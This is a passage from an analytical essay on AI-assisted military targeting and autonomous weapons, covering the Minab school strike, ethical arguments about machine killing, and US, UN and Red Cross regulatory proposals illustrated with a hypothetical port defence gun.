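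The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Shalev reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile. Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the UN mission called the school "clearly identifiable" and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Amnesty found that guided weapons had also hit 12 structures in the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound, and concluded that US forces had failed to take feasible precautions.

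The UN finding means that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at. It does not show that anyone involved knew the building was a school.

The Pentagon has not published its explanation of the error. In July, a CNN story carried by Egypt Independent, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), reported that leaders had not ordered the intelligence review that is standard after such a strike. In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon would hold back its nearly finished report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). A few days later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the investigation was continuing, according to RIA Novosti's *Хегсет* (2026). The public explanation therefore comes mainly from unnamed officials, satellite images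 and outside investigators.

### A correction that did not reach the target list

The school stood on land that had once belonged to the compound, and American databases still listed the site as military. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's investigation, which drew on officials involved in the unreleased review. Commercial satellite images suggest that by 2017 the school was walled off from the compound and had its own entrances. An image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

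One analyst reportedly noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main target database. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees both that database and its delayed replacement. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws, the agency did not address them directly but said its analysts do thorough work.

In terms of Sari's four elements of verification, the attackers found the building in the file but failed to assess whether the file was still reliable. His example from Britain's military manual, an enemy headquarters whose unit has moved, is almost the same situation. A high threshold for matching the building to its file would have made no difference. If 2 per cent of listed buildings passed into civilian use each year, about 17 per cent would be civilian after nine years without an update, although every file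 would still describe a military site.

Several checks could have caught the mistake:

- **Comparing satellite images.** New images would have shown the school's walls and separate entrance. It is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.
- **A civilian-harm review.** Erfan writes that no specialist in civilian harm examined the site before the strike. Central Command's team for this work had shrunk from ten people to one.
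- **Warnings in the database.** Senior commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. This claim comes from CNN by way of Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), an Iranian state broadcaster's report, and nobody has publicly established that the school's own file carried such a warning.

The pace of the campaign left little time to review targets. American forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because staff worked in parallel and had prepared some targets beforehand. But Bloomberg's sources said they had much less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts.

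### What part AI played at Minab

American officials have confirmed that AI helped choose targets in the campaign as a whole. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, to identify top-priority targets and help select weapons. Maven combines intelligence from many sources and cuts planning time from hours or days to minutes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Central Command, citing the investigation, declined to comment on whether AI had a role in the school strike.

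No public evidence shows whether Maven suggested the school, ranked it among other targets or carried it over from an existing list. Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg listed over-reliance on AI, old intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts among the causes. Some Central Command personnel had reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab.

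These accounts are compatible. The software may have made no recognition error, while its users assumed it was performing a check that nobody had assigned to it. But both sides have an interest in who gets blamed. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Officials may find it easier to blame a program than Hegseth, who ordered the cuts to the civilian-harm staff. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups the strike with Kunduz and Kabul as preventable errors.

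Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 argued that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their warning that AI targeting could outpace people's ability to verify it. The Minab case partly supports their argument. A reviewer who saw only the old file would have had little reason to reject the target, so his approval would not have been an independent check. But haste was only part of the problem, since the analyst's correction had gone unused for more than six years.

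The military has responded by using more AI to check targeting intelligence. Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded AI reviews of intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Palantir has added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Some targeting experts also propose automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps, The Decoder reports.

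This resembles the machine veto that Devitt and colleagues proposed, and it seems well suited to a case like Minab, where public information showed a school on the site. But it would help only if an alert stopped the strike until somebody resolved it, because commanders in a hurry can ignore an alert that just appears on a screen.

An earlier case shows how hard it is to determine AI's role in a particular death. After American strikes in Iraq in February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said that machine learning had helped to identify the targets. Airwars reports that the military later admitted one civilian casualty. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan names Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, as the first publicly known victim of a strike for which officials acknowledged AI-assisted targeting. That acknowledgement does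 not establish whether the software identified the place where he died or whether analysts would have chosen it anyway.

### More strikes on lawful targets

Shereshevsky's main concern is that recommending lawful targets faster can itself increase civilian deaths, and better checking would not remove that danger. He presents this as a theoretical argument, but reporting from Gaza gives it some support. According to the New York Times, the Israeli military struck much of its pre-war list of vetted targets within days and then used AI on a vast scale to find more. Without the software, it might have had to slow down, or it might have kept bombing on weaker intelligence, which could have killed more civilians in each strike.

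Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany suggest tightening the rule of proportionality for strikes that rely on decision-support systems. The law could presume that such a strike is illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed numerical limit, or allow civilian harm only when the target is especially valuable. Either rule would apply to the reported practice of accepting up to 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant. Shereshevsky acknowledges that governments would struggle to define a high-value target, and that a fixed limit could encourage fighters to hide among even more civilians.

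A limit on each strike would still allow an army any number of strikes below it. Enforcing the rule would also require proof that software had helped select the target, and Israel denies that Lavender identifies militants. A limit that applied to every strike, however the army found the target, would avoid that dispute.

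## Moral arguments for and against machine decisions to kill

Some people would object to an autonomous weapon even if a fair trial showed that it made fewer false engagements than soldiers in the same scenes, because they think that leaving the decision to kill to a machine wrongs the person killed. Philosophers call arguments from duties, like this one, deontological and arguments from results consequentialist.

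### A robot that can afford to wait

The roboticist Ronald Arkin calls the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable" and thinks technology should reduce it. He says he opposes all killing but expects wars to continue. His best-known argument is that a robot can be conservative about firing when identification is uncertain because it has no life to protect, whereas a soldier who waits to identify a figure in a doorway may be killed.

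The formula for β shows how much difference this could make. Suppose a soldier counts all deaths equally, and an enemy he spares has a 50 per cent chance of killing him and will kill 0.2 other people on average. Sparing an enemy then leads to 0.7 deaths on average, and shooting a bystander leads to one, so the soldier should fire if he is more than 59 per cent sure that the target is an enemy. Without the risk to the shooter, the threshold rises to 83 per cent.

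The argument that a robot can hold fire because it has no life to protect works only if the army can accept losing the robot. Patriot and Phalanx have no lives of their own to protect either, but armies give them loose thresholds because they defend people. Waiting must also produce useful information about the target. The coalition drone that filmed the Razzo family's houses in Mosul could wait, but its footage did not show who lived there.

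A person can also make the decision from a safe place. The team in Qatar that ordered the Kabul strike was in no danger and watched the car for eight hours. Arkin's argument therefore supports remotely controlled weapons as much as autonomous ones, except where jamming cuts the link or a person would react too slowly.

Trabucco and Heller (2022), in *Beyond the Ban*, summarise Arkin's other reasons. He expects machines to have better sensors, combine information faster and feel no fear or hatred. He also expects them to avoid "scenario fulfilment", the habit of fitting new information to an expected story, which affected much of the Vincennes crew. They could also report crimes by the soldiers beside them, though an unarmed camera could do that too.

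### Real soldiers and real machines

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Heller argues that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his fear and anger. Research on people under stress finds that they fall well short of this ideal. Trabucco and Heller cite studies in which noise, heat, lack of sleep and time pressure degrade performance. Tank gunners are worse at identifying vehicles when they do two tasks at once. In one set of experiments, people holding a gun were more likely to think that others were holding guns.

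They apply this research to the Afghan girls whom American soldiers attacked while the girls were cutting grass. The soldiers had to recognise that the girls wore ordinary clothes without military emblems and were cutting grass with sickles. A machine would not have been tired or frightened, but it would still have had to tell a sickle from a rifle, and nobody has shown that a machine could.

Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Trabucco and Heller report that friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles lost in the 1991 Gulf War, or 77 per cent. That share is high partly because Iraq destroyed so few, and it does not measure how often gunners fired at the wrong target.

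They also claim that a machine would not identify a vehicle as an enemy's just because enemies were expected there. But a weapon that adjusted its threshold using the formula for β would do something very similar, and a wrong estimate of how common targets are would cause errors as bad as those caused by a gunner's wrong expectation.

Trabucco and Heller call their comparison "impressionistic" and accept that machine judgement lags behind human judgement. They propose listing the mental tasks that each legal rule requires, measuring how well people and machines perform them now, and estimating how far each could improve. Heller is right that machines should be compared with real soldiers, but the comparison should also use real machines, with the outdated databases, badly chosen thresholds and hurried commanders that armies would give them.

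### A bomb or a drone

The philosopher Nathan Wood argues that the principle of distinction, the duty to attack only lawful targets, cannot justify a ban on all autonomous weapons. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), he points out that bombs cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians either, so the law regulates how people use them. An anti-tank weapon that sometimes mistakes bulldozers for tanks may be lawful in some places but not others. Deptula goes further in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, arguing that a ban would be counterproductive because well-designed weapons in experienced hands can make the use of force more ethical.

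Wood imagines an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilians among the soldiers inside. The target is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would kill every soldier but would also shoot three to five civilians, because it would mistake mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood concludes that the attacker must use the drone, since the law requires attackers to minimise civilian harm.

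Someone might object that the bomb kills the cleaners incidentally, while the drone targets them. Wood replies that a drone is not an agent and cannot attack anyone. The only attacker is the person who launches the weapon, and that person directs it at the headquarters whether it is a bomb or a drone.

The most doubtful step in Wood's argument is treating the headquarters as the target and the cleaner's death as incidental. Sari reads the duty to verify as covering the particular people who will be hit, and the drone picks out a cleaner and shoots her. If soldiers had stormed the building and shot her, nobody would say that they had attacked only the headquarters. On Wood's account, an army could name a whole city block as its target and treat every mistaken shooting there as incidental, as long as the expected total was proportionate.

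The example also omits an obvious precaution: setting the drone to fire only at people in uniform. The drone finds the soldiers by their uniforms, which it recognises reliably, and shoots the cleaners because it also fires at people who seem to be armed. Firing only at uniforms would spare most of the cleaners and still kill the soldiers. The duty to minimise harm seems to require that setting before allowing three to five deaths.

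Wood's wider conclusion does not depend on this example. Distinction gives no reason to ban a deep-sea mine such as CAPTOR, for example.

### Respect and dignity

Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, argued that a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of a decision to kill, even if it is more accurate than a person. He wanted a human being to make each decision afresh because he thought the victim might otherwise become merely "an object eligible for mechanized targeting". The Red Cross argues that people who activate an autonomous weapon may not be applying their own intent to each attack, because they do not know exactly what it will hit, where or when. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that the rules of war require respect for the enemy's humanity and that autonomous weapons violate this requirement.

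Heller, who quotes all three, replies that the people who choose what kinds of target the machine will attack have made the decision to kill, and that the machine decides nothing. Sparrow partly agrees, since he accepts that a person can use a robot as a tool to try to kill someone without knowing who it will be.

Heller also argues that the objection would condemn weapons that armies have used for decades. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet does not see the people below. Gunners who fire back at a battery found by radar do not know who is standing near it, and a homing torpedo may attack any submarine in range. But a defender of dignity could accept that some of these weapons are disrespectful too and still oppose adding another. Heller's examples include the American drone strikes on unidentified men whose behaviour looked suspicious, which many lawyers condemned for much the same reason.

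Wood's headquarters is a harder case for the dignity argument. Anyone who would allow the bomb but forbid the drone must explain why it is more respectful to kill ten civilians unseen than to kill five by mistaking them for soldiers. The civilians inside would presumably choose the drone, because the bomb is certain to kill them. The enemy soldiers could not surrender to the bomb, but they might be able to surrender to a drone that recognised raised hands. When the alternative is a shell or bomb that kills more people, using the drone seems more respectful of human dignity.

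The objection is stronger when the alternative is a soldier at close range, who can speak to people, notice that someone is confused and take prisoners. An army that replaces the soldier with a machine takes away the victim's chance of being spared in these ways.

Some critics also think that killing should burden the killer, or that an honourable soldier must risk his own life. Heller answers that most soldiers in a firefight are trying to survive, and that many studies find less post-traumatic stress among drone operators than among soldiers in close combat. The people who program or launch an autonomous weapon may also feel a burden. *Conscientious Centaurs* supports this by arguing that working closely with such machines could expose soldiers to new kinds of moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe was wrong. Requiring soldiers to take avoidable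 risks would also mean more deaths, many among people who did not choose to fight.

Heller concedes that nobody can refute a person who rejects machine killing regardless of the results. But few critics hold that position consistently. Sparrow, for example, accepts that fewer civilian deaths would create "a strong consequentialist case" for these weapons. If results matter, dignity is one consideration among several, and its defenders have to say how many extra deaths they would accept to preserve it.

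### Mercy and refusal

Soldiers sometimes choose to spare enemies whom the law allows them to kill. Heller discusses an example from the philosopher Michael Walzer, set at Anzio in the Second World War. British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather, unaware that he was exposed. After some debate, they scared him away. Their sergeant said they should have killed him, because he would now tell his friends where their trenches were.

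Alex Leveringhaus, another philosopher, thinks armies should preserve this freedom not to pull the trigger. Heller replies that about 90 per cent of American soldiers in Vietnam fired at the enemy in combat, and that an enemy who is spared may later kill someone. He is right that mercy can lead to later deaths, but it still has value. An army could program a machine to ignore unarmed enemies who are resting. The machine would then spare the man at Anzio, but only because someone had foreseen a case like his.

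Refusing unlawful orders could protect many people. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that a machine without moral judgement cannot resist an immoral order as a soldier might. Heller answers that engineers could program it never to attack anything it identifies as civilian, and prevent commanders from overriding the rule. He adds that soldiers seem far more likely to obey criminal orders than to refuse them, given how many civilians armed groups murder each year. But the number of murders doesn't show how often soldiers refuse, because refusals, unlike massacres, usually leave no evidence.

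A built-in rule also protects civilians only while the people who control the software want to keep it. A government that plans a massacre must find enough soldiers willing to carry it out, but with autonomous weapons it might need only a few programmers and technicians. In an interview with the Fondazione Bassetti, Arkin said that commanders can also order troops to do wrong, and that deliberately disabling a machine's limits should leave a clear line of responsibility. That would help prosecutors who could obtain the records, but only after the killings.

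The essay *Crimes of Dispassion* disputes that machines would be safer because they feel no hatred. It links systematic violence to colonial wars, ethnic cleansing and genocide. A machine that cannot panic may commit fewer murders in the heat of battle, but it would not prevent murders that someone has planned calmly.

### Who answers for a wrongful death

Sparrow thinks it is wrong to use weapons with sophisticated AI unless someone can be held responsible for what the weapons do. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, explain why it may be difficult to hold anyone responsible. The commander, the programmer, the manufacturer and the officials who reviewed the weapon can each say that they had a small role and could not have predicted the attack. A war crime requires a guilty state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness,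 and perhaps none of them had one.

Heller replies that human soldiers leave gaps in responsibility too, so critics have to show that machines would widen those gaps. A person who launches an autonomous weapon knowing that it will kill civilians unlawfully is as guilty as one who shoots them with a rifle. A commander can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by his subordinates. In the Naser Orić case, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that prosecutors need not identify the individual culprits if they can show that the culprits belonged to a group under the commander's control.

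That ruling doesn't help when no subordinate committed a crime. If the programmer was careful and the operator had no warning, the commander has no crime to answer for. The same is true of an honest human mistake, which is how the Air Force's inspector general described the Kabul strike. But after a weapon first fails this way, its users know about the danger and will find it much harder to claim innocence if it happens again.

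Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, reports that ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, Ukraine, in 2024. He argues that laws written for human decisions fail to cover such attacks, but he also quotes a Ukrainian drone maker who said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Someone who launches a weapon knowing this has made a decision that existing law can judge. If they also knew that civilians were in the area, the weapon's autonomy would not excuse them.

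On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia when their operators could no longer control them. According to *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026), the drones' developers had trained them to find fuel canisters, which someone had identified near a petrol station. One drone misjudged its flight path and exploded beside people running for shelter, killing three. Moffett thinks treating all fuel canisters as targets was probably a war crime. If so, investigators should look for whoever chose the target profile. It is harder to blame anyone for the navigation error, but the same is true of a fault in a conventional missile.

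Putting a person in the loop makes it easier to find someone to blame, but not always fairly, as Douer and Meyer warn.

### A mistaken order in Khowst

In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, who led an American Ranger platoon, describes a 27-hour battle in Afghanistan's Khowst mountains in August 2009. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was following his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire, and his men wounded two fellow Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

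Ramos accepts that AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor data and pointing out contradictions. But he wants people to keep making the decision in close ground combat. He says a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers judge which by reading context and behaviour, he argues, while a computer only compares patterns. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are simpler.

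His case does not show that human judgement is more accurate. He relied on experienced soldiers and several sources that agreed, and he was still wrong. The sources may have been less independent than they seemed, because men who expect an approaching enemy can easily misread the same movement. A machine with the same reports might have made the same mistake, or it might have had data on where the other Rangers were.

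He is more persuasive about responsibility. He could explain what he had believed, admit that he was wrong and change how he led. An army can correct every copy of its software at once after an accident, but the software cannot answer to the people it hurt. His experience does not settle the moral question of whether keeping a human accountable justifies more accidents. His claim that AI can never supply the necessary judgement is a prediction about technology that may turn out to be wrong.

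### Strong control, with exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini take a middle position. They want human control to catch failures before they kill anyone, keep someone accountable and ensure that a moral agent decides whether to kill. They adapt roboticist Noel Sharkey's five-level scale of human control and would require one of the two highest levels unless governments agreed on an exception.

| Level | What people and software do | When it would be acceptable |
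|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | By default |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve | Targets that people fixed in advance, or places such as deserts and high seas without civilians |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can stop it | Defence against incoming shells and missiles |
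| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Never |

Each exception would depend on the mission, the place and the weapon's abilities. A weapon that searched for a long time, learned its own rules or flew in a swarm would need more control because it would be harder to predict. Level 5 would include Britain's Brimstone missile when it searches an area for its own targets. That function did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a person select the target with a laser. Level 5 would not include a salvo of missiles fired at a particular line of tanks, because a person has already chosen the tanks.

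This scheme allows Phalanx without allowing the same autonomy in a city street, but its boundaries are debatable. Patriot was a defensive weapon under human supervision when it shot down the Tornado, so the exception for defence also needs a condition about how many friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby. The ban on level 5, meanwhile, would apply to the Harpy even in an empty desert, where its errors may be easier to predict than those of a tired crew. The default levels could also provide little protection in practice. Officers who approved Lavender's names in 20 seconds made the final decision without the understanding that Amoroso and Tamburrini want operators to have.

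Heller prefers "meaningful human certification", an idea from M. L. Cummings in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Before launch, people would choose a lawful target and certify that the weapon can complete the mission, with more time and less stress than an operator has in battle. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, similarly wants American policy to define human judgement across the whole engagement process, instead of focusing on what an operator can do after activation. But early decisions can also be wrong. Botzer's students chose their thresholds calmly and in advance, and still largely ignored how bad each mistake would be. People who certify a weapon before launch also cannot know about a family that arrives afterwards.

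Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, doubt that a sharp line separates predictable weapons from unpredictable ones. They would assess how likely and how severe each harm would be, so a very unpredictable weapon that could do almost no damage might be acceptable. They want many different parties to deliberate over how much risk to tolerate, but admit it is hard to say who belongs to the relevant global community. An army would probably set different limits from the people living under its drones, who bear most of the risk.

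### Deaths per strike or per war

A weapon that makes each war less deadly might also make wars more common. Sharkey argues that voters restrain governments partly because they see their own soldiers come home dead, and that robots would weaken this restraint. Heller considers this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons, and even stronger than its supporters realise. In survey experiments in two Western countries, people also supported military action less as foreign civilian deaths rose. A weapon that spared both soldiers and civilians would therefore remove two reasons for voters to oppose a war.

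Suppose an average war kills 10,000 people, including 1,000 civilians in false engagements. A machine that halved the false engagements would reduce deaths per war by 5 per cent, and one extra war for every 19 would cancel that benefit. If the machine also saved 1,000 soldiers in each war, the number of wars would have to rise by about 18 per cent to cancel the benefit. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a small increase in the number of wars can outweigh a large improvement in accuracy when false engagements cause only a small share of the deaths.

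Heller still rejects a ban on these grounds because it would try to prevent wars by keeping soldiers in danger, including those defending their own country, as in Ukraine. The same reasoning would also count against high-altitude bombers, long-range rockets and even sniper rifles. The problem is therefore not unique to autonomous weapons, but that doesn't make the extra wars less harmful.

Cheap autonomous defences could also make wars less frequent by discouraging invasions. The surveys measured support for military action, not how often governments start wars, so they cannot show which effect would be larger.

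The right way to count deaths depends on who is choosing the weapon. A commander who must attack one building with either a bomb or a drone has little influence over how many wars his country fights, so he should compare the deaths from each option, including deaths in any later strikes that his choice makes likely. A government deciding whether to buy thousands of autonomous drones must also consider how often it and its rivals would use them. If the drones would lead to more frequent attacks, the government could have good reason not to buy them even if they would make fewer mistakes than soldiers.

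## What governments and campaigners propose

The main American, UN and Red Cross proposals would control the engagement threshold indirectly rather than set a number for it. They would limit where a weapon may fire and at what targets, require a person to approve or supervise attacks, or let commanders choose the threshold once officials have tested the weapon.

### A gun in a crowded port

A hypothetical case helps compare these proposals. A warship lies beside a ferry terminal, and an automatic gun on the quay protects it from missiles and explosive drone boats. Like Phalanx, the gun has a range of about a mile, so it has about five seconds to stop a missile and about 80 to stop a drone boat moving at 20 metres per second. Holding fire can be deadly in a port. In October 2000, two men steered a small boat full of explosives up to the destroyer USS Cole in Aden, Yemen, and killed 17 sailors.

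Suppose 2,000 fast boats approach the ship in a year and 10 of them are attackers. The gun's sensors have a d′ of 3. The navy could also mark off an exclusion zone with buoys and patrol boats, which would keep away 95 per cent of the civilian boats but none of the attackers.

| Certainty required | Exclusion zone | Civilian boats hit | Attackers stopped | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | No | 0 | 2 | 8 |
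| More than 50% | No | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | Yes | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More than 50% | Yes | 1 | 8 | 2 |

With the zone, the gun stops more attackers at 90 per cent certainty than it did at 50 per cent without the zone, because a far larger share of the boats that still approach are hostile. This works only if the navy adjusts the cut-off to the new traffic. The zone can also cause errors, because a boat that drifts past the buoys with a broken radio now looks like an attacker.

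### The Pentagon's directive and the Senate's text

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States said that the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon. It added that an operator who approves a machine's recommendations by reflex exercises little judgement, even though he controls every shot. The policy therefore allows a weapon to choose its own targets, without a person approving each attack, if commanders have used enough judgement in deciding to activate it.

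The directive relies mainly on review. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided they do not select people as targets. The port gun could therefore be exempt from senior review, though it would still need testing and legal review. The exemption makes sense on the open ocean, but it applies however many ferries are nearby. In the port, the local commander would decide whether to use a strict setting or an exclusion zone. The commander could also loosen the setting quickly during an attack, which would reduce missed targets but put the ferries at greater risk.

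The revision the White House ordered in June 2026 was due within 90 days. The government had published no new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. Its provisions on autonomous weapons, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), would write the directive's review process into law. They would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but spell out more of what that phrase requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if it failed. The Pentagon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a new repository would collect reports of system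 failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The rules would bind the Pentagon only if both houses passed a final bill that included them and the president signed it.

The Senate text would let the navy set the port gun's threshold. Its most immediate benefit would be the shutdown control, which could stop the gun after one wrong shot but would rarely prevent that shot. A nervous operator could also shut the gun down during a real attack.

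The records might do more good over time. If the gun logged its score for every boat, analysts could count the ferries that came close to the cut-off and tighten the cut-off before anyone died. If the Pentagon published these logs, they could also help supply the missing comparison between machines and people. Testing may be the weak point. The text assigns it to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, and the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

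### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A supplier can also restrict how an army uses its product. In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, because the company refused to allow the model's use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose.

In a public statement in February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to run them and would endanger troops and civilians. He said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable. Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in using AI for weapons without human involvement, and that the law and military policy already governed the matter.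 They objected to a contractor deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. When Anthropic refused to change its position, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued.

Amodei's concern about reliability fits the evidence that language models state their confidence poorly and that recognition software can fail in unfamiliar conditions. But the concern is about current systems, and better models could resolve it. The Pentagon's position also has merit, since elected governments, unlike companies, answer for how their armies fight. However, the directive's wording is flexible enough that "any lawful purpose" could include fully autonomous weapons, regardless of what officials currently intend.

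Anthropic's restriction would hardly affect the port gun, which would use specialised radar software against missiles. It would matter if the navy wanted a general-purpose model to judge from video which boats looked hostile and fire without human approval. The restriction would then prevent errors caused by the model's overconfidence, but if the model recognised attackers better than the older software, it would also lead to more missed targets. The restriction did not cover software that recommends targets for people to approve, so it would not have prevented the kind of hurried approval reported in Gaza.

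### What "meaningful human control" means

Campaigners usually ask for meaningful human control, the demand that people keep enough understanding and influence over each use of force. The campaign group Article 36 (2016) lists four elements:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the technology, the intended outcome and the setting
- timely human judgement and action, with the potential to intervene in time
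- accountability

Article 36 acknowledges that it hasn't specified how much of each element is enough, and offers the list as a framework for working that out. Amoroso and Tamburrini note in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems* that even supporters of requiring such control disagree about what it involves. The phrase "meaningful human control" can refer to at least three arrangements, which would work very differently at the port.

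| Meaning of control | What people do at the port | Errors it could prevent | Errors it could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each shot | An operator checks each boat on camera before the gun fires | Shots at a ferry or pilot boat that the operator recognises | Missiles that hit before anyone can answer, and attackers who get through while the operator checks others |
| Supervising | An operator watches and can stop the gun | Repeated shots at the wrong boat, or at several | Attackers missed because the operator stops the gun by mistake |
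| Setting limits in advance | Officers choose target types, hours and directions of fire, using test results from similar harbours | Shots towards the terminal, or at types of boat that testers found hard to classify | Attackers that come from a forbidden direction or do not fit the permitted types |

The navy could combine these arrangements by having a person approve shots at boats, which leave 80 seconds to check the camera, and letting the gun fire automatically at missiles coming in from the sea. A rule requiring approval for every shot would force the navy to switch off its missile defence or break the rule. A rule accepting any supervision would let the gun fire at boats automatically even when there was ample time for a person to approve the shot.

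The wording in the UN talks has shifted between these meanings. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) describes a debate in September 2025 over the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". A year later, delegates used the phrase "control and human judgment", which Italy said people could exercise "directly or indirectly". Turkey stated for the record that this does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. If indirect control is enough, the officer who loaded the gun's target profile a month ago may satisfy the requirement.

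### Red Cross and campaign proposals

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants limits that do not depend on how anyone interprets control. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it supports a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also asks governments for two rules that the UN experts' July draft left out.

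One proposal would ban autonomous weapons that target people. It would cover weapons with a target profile that represents a person and weapons triggered when someone approaches or touches them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk killing civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. It also worries that police would use these weapons and that armed groups and criminals would obtain them.

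The other rule would allow autonomous weapons to strike only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. Other targets, such as a civilian bus carrying troops, are lawful only because of where they are or how soldiers use or intend to use them, and may be civilian again by the time the weapon strikes. According to the ICRC, this restriction appeared in earlier drafts, including the December version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025).

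Neither rule sets a level of certainty, but both reduce the harm from a wrong or outdated profile. The ban on targeting people would keep the weapon out of the market street with one fighter among 200 men. The ban would also rule out a weapon that fired only at fighters shooting from an empty ridge, where it might protect the defenders and endanger no civilians. The ICRC would reply that nobody can count on such weapons being used only in places like the ridge.

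At the port, the gun could still fire automatically at missiles and at boats built as weapons, but not at a fishing boat packed with explosives, which is military only because of how it is used. That would protect fishermen whose boats resembled a converted one. The boat used to attack the Cole, however, looked like ordinary harbour traffic, so a sentry would have to recognise the next one and decide to fire. The ban on targeting people would also leave sentries to stop divers carrying mines. The sentries might miss an attacker that the gun would have hit, although a converted fishing boat would be hard for the gun to recognise too.

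Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* proposes a model for a treaty that would require meaningful human control over the use of force and prohibit weapons that operate without it. Whether the port gun would be legal depends on how the treaty defined that control. A strict definition would ban the gun's automatic mode against missiles, which is the use with the strongest case for a low engagement threshold.

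### The UN experts' report

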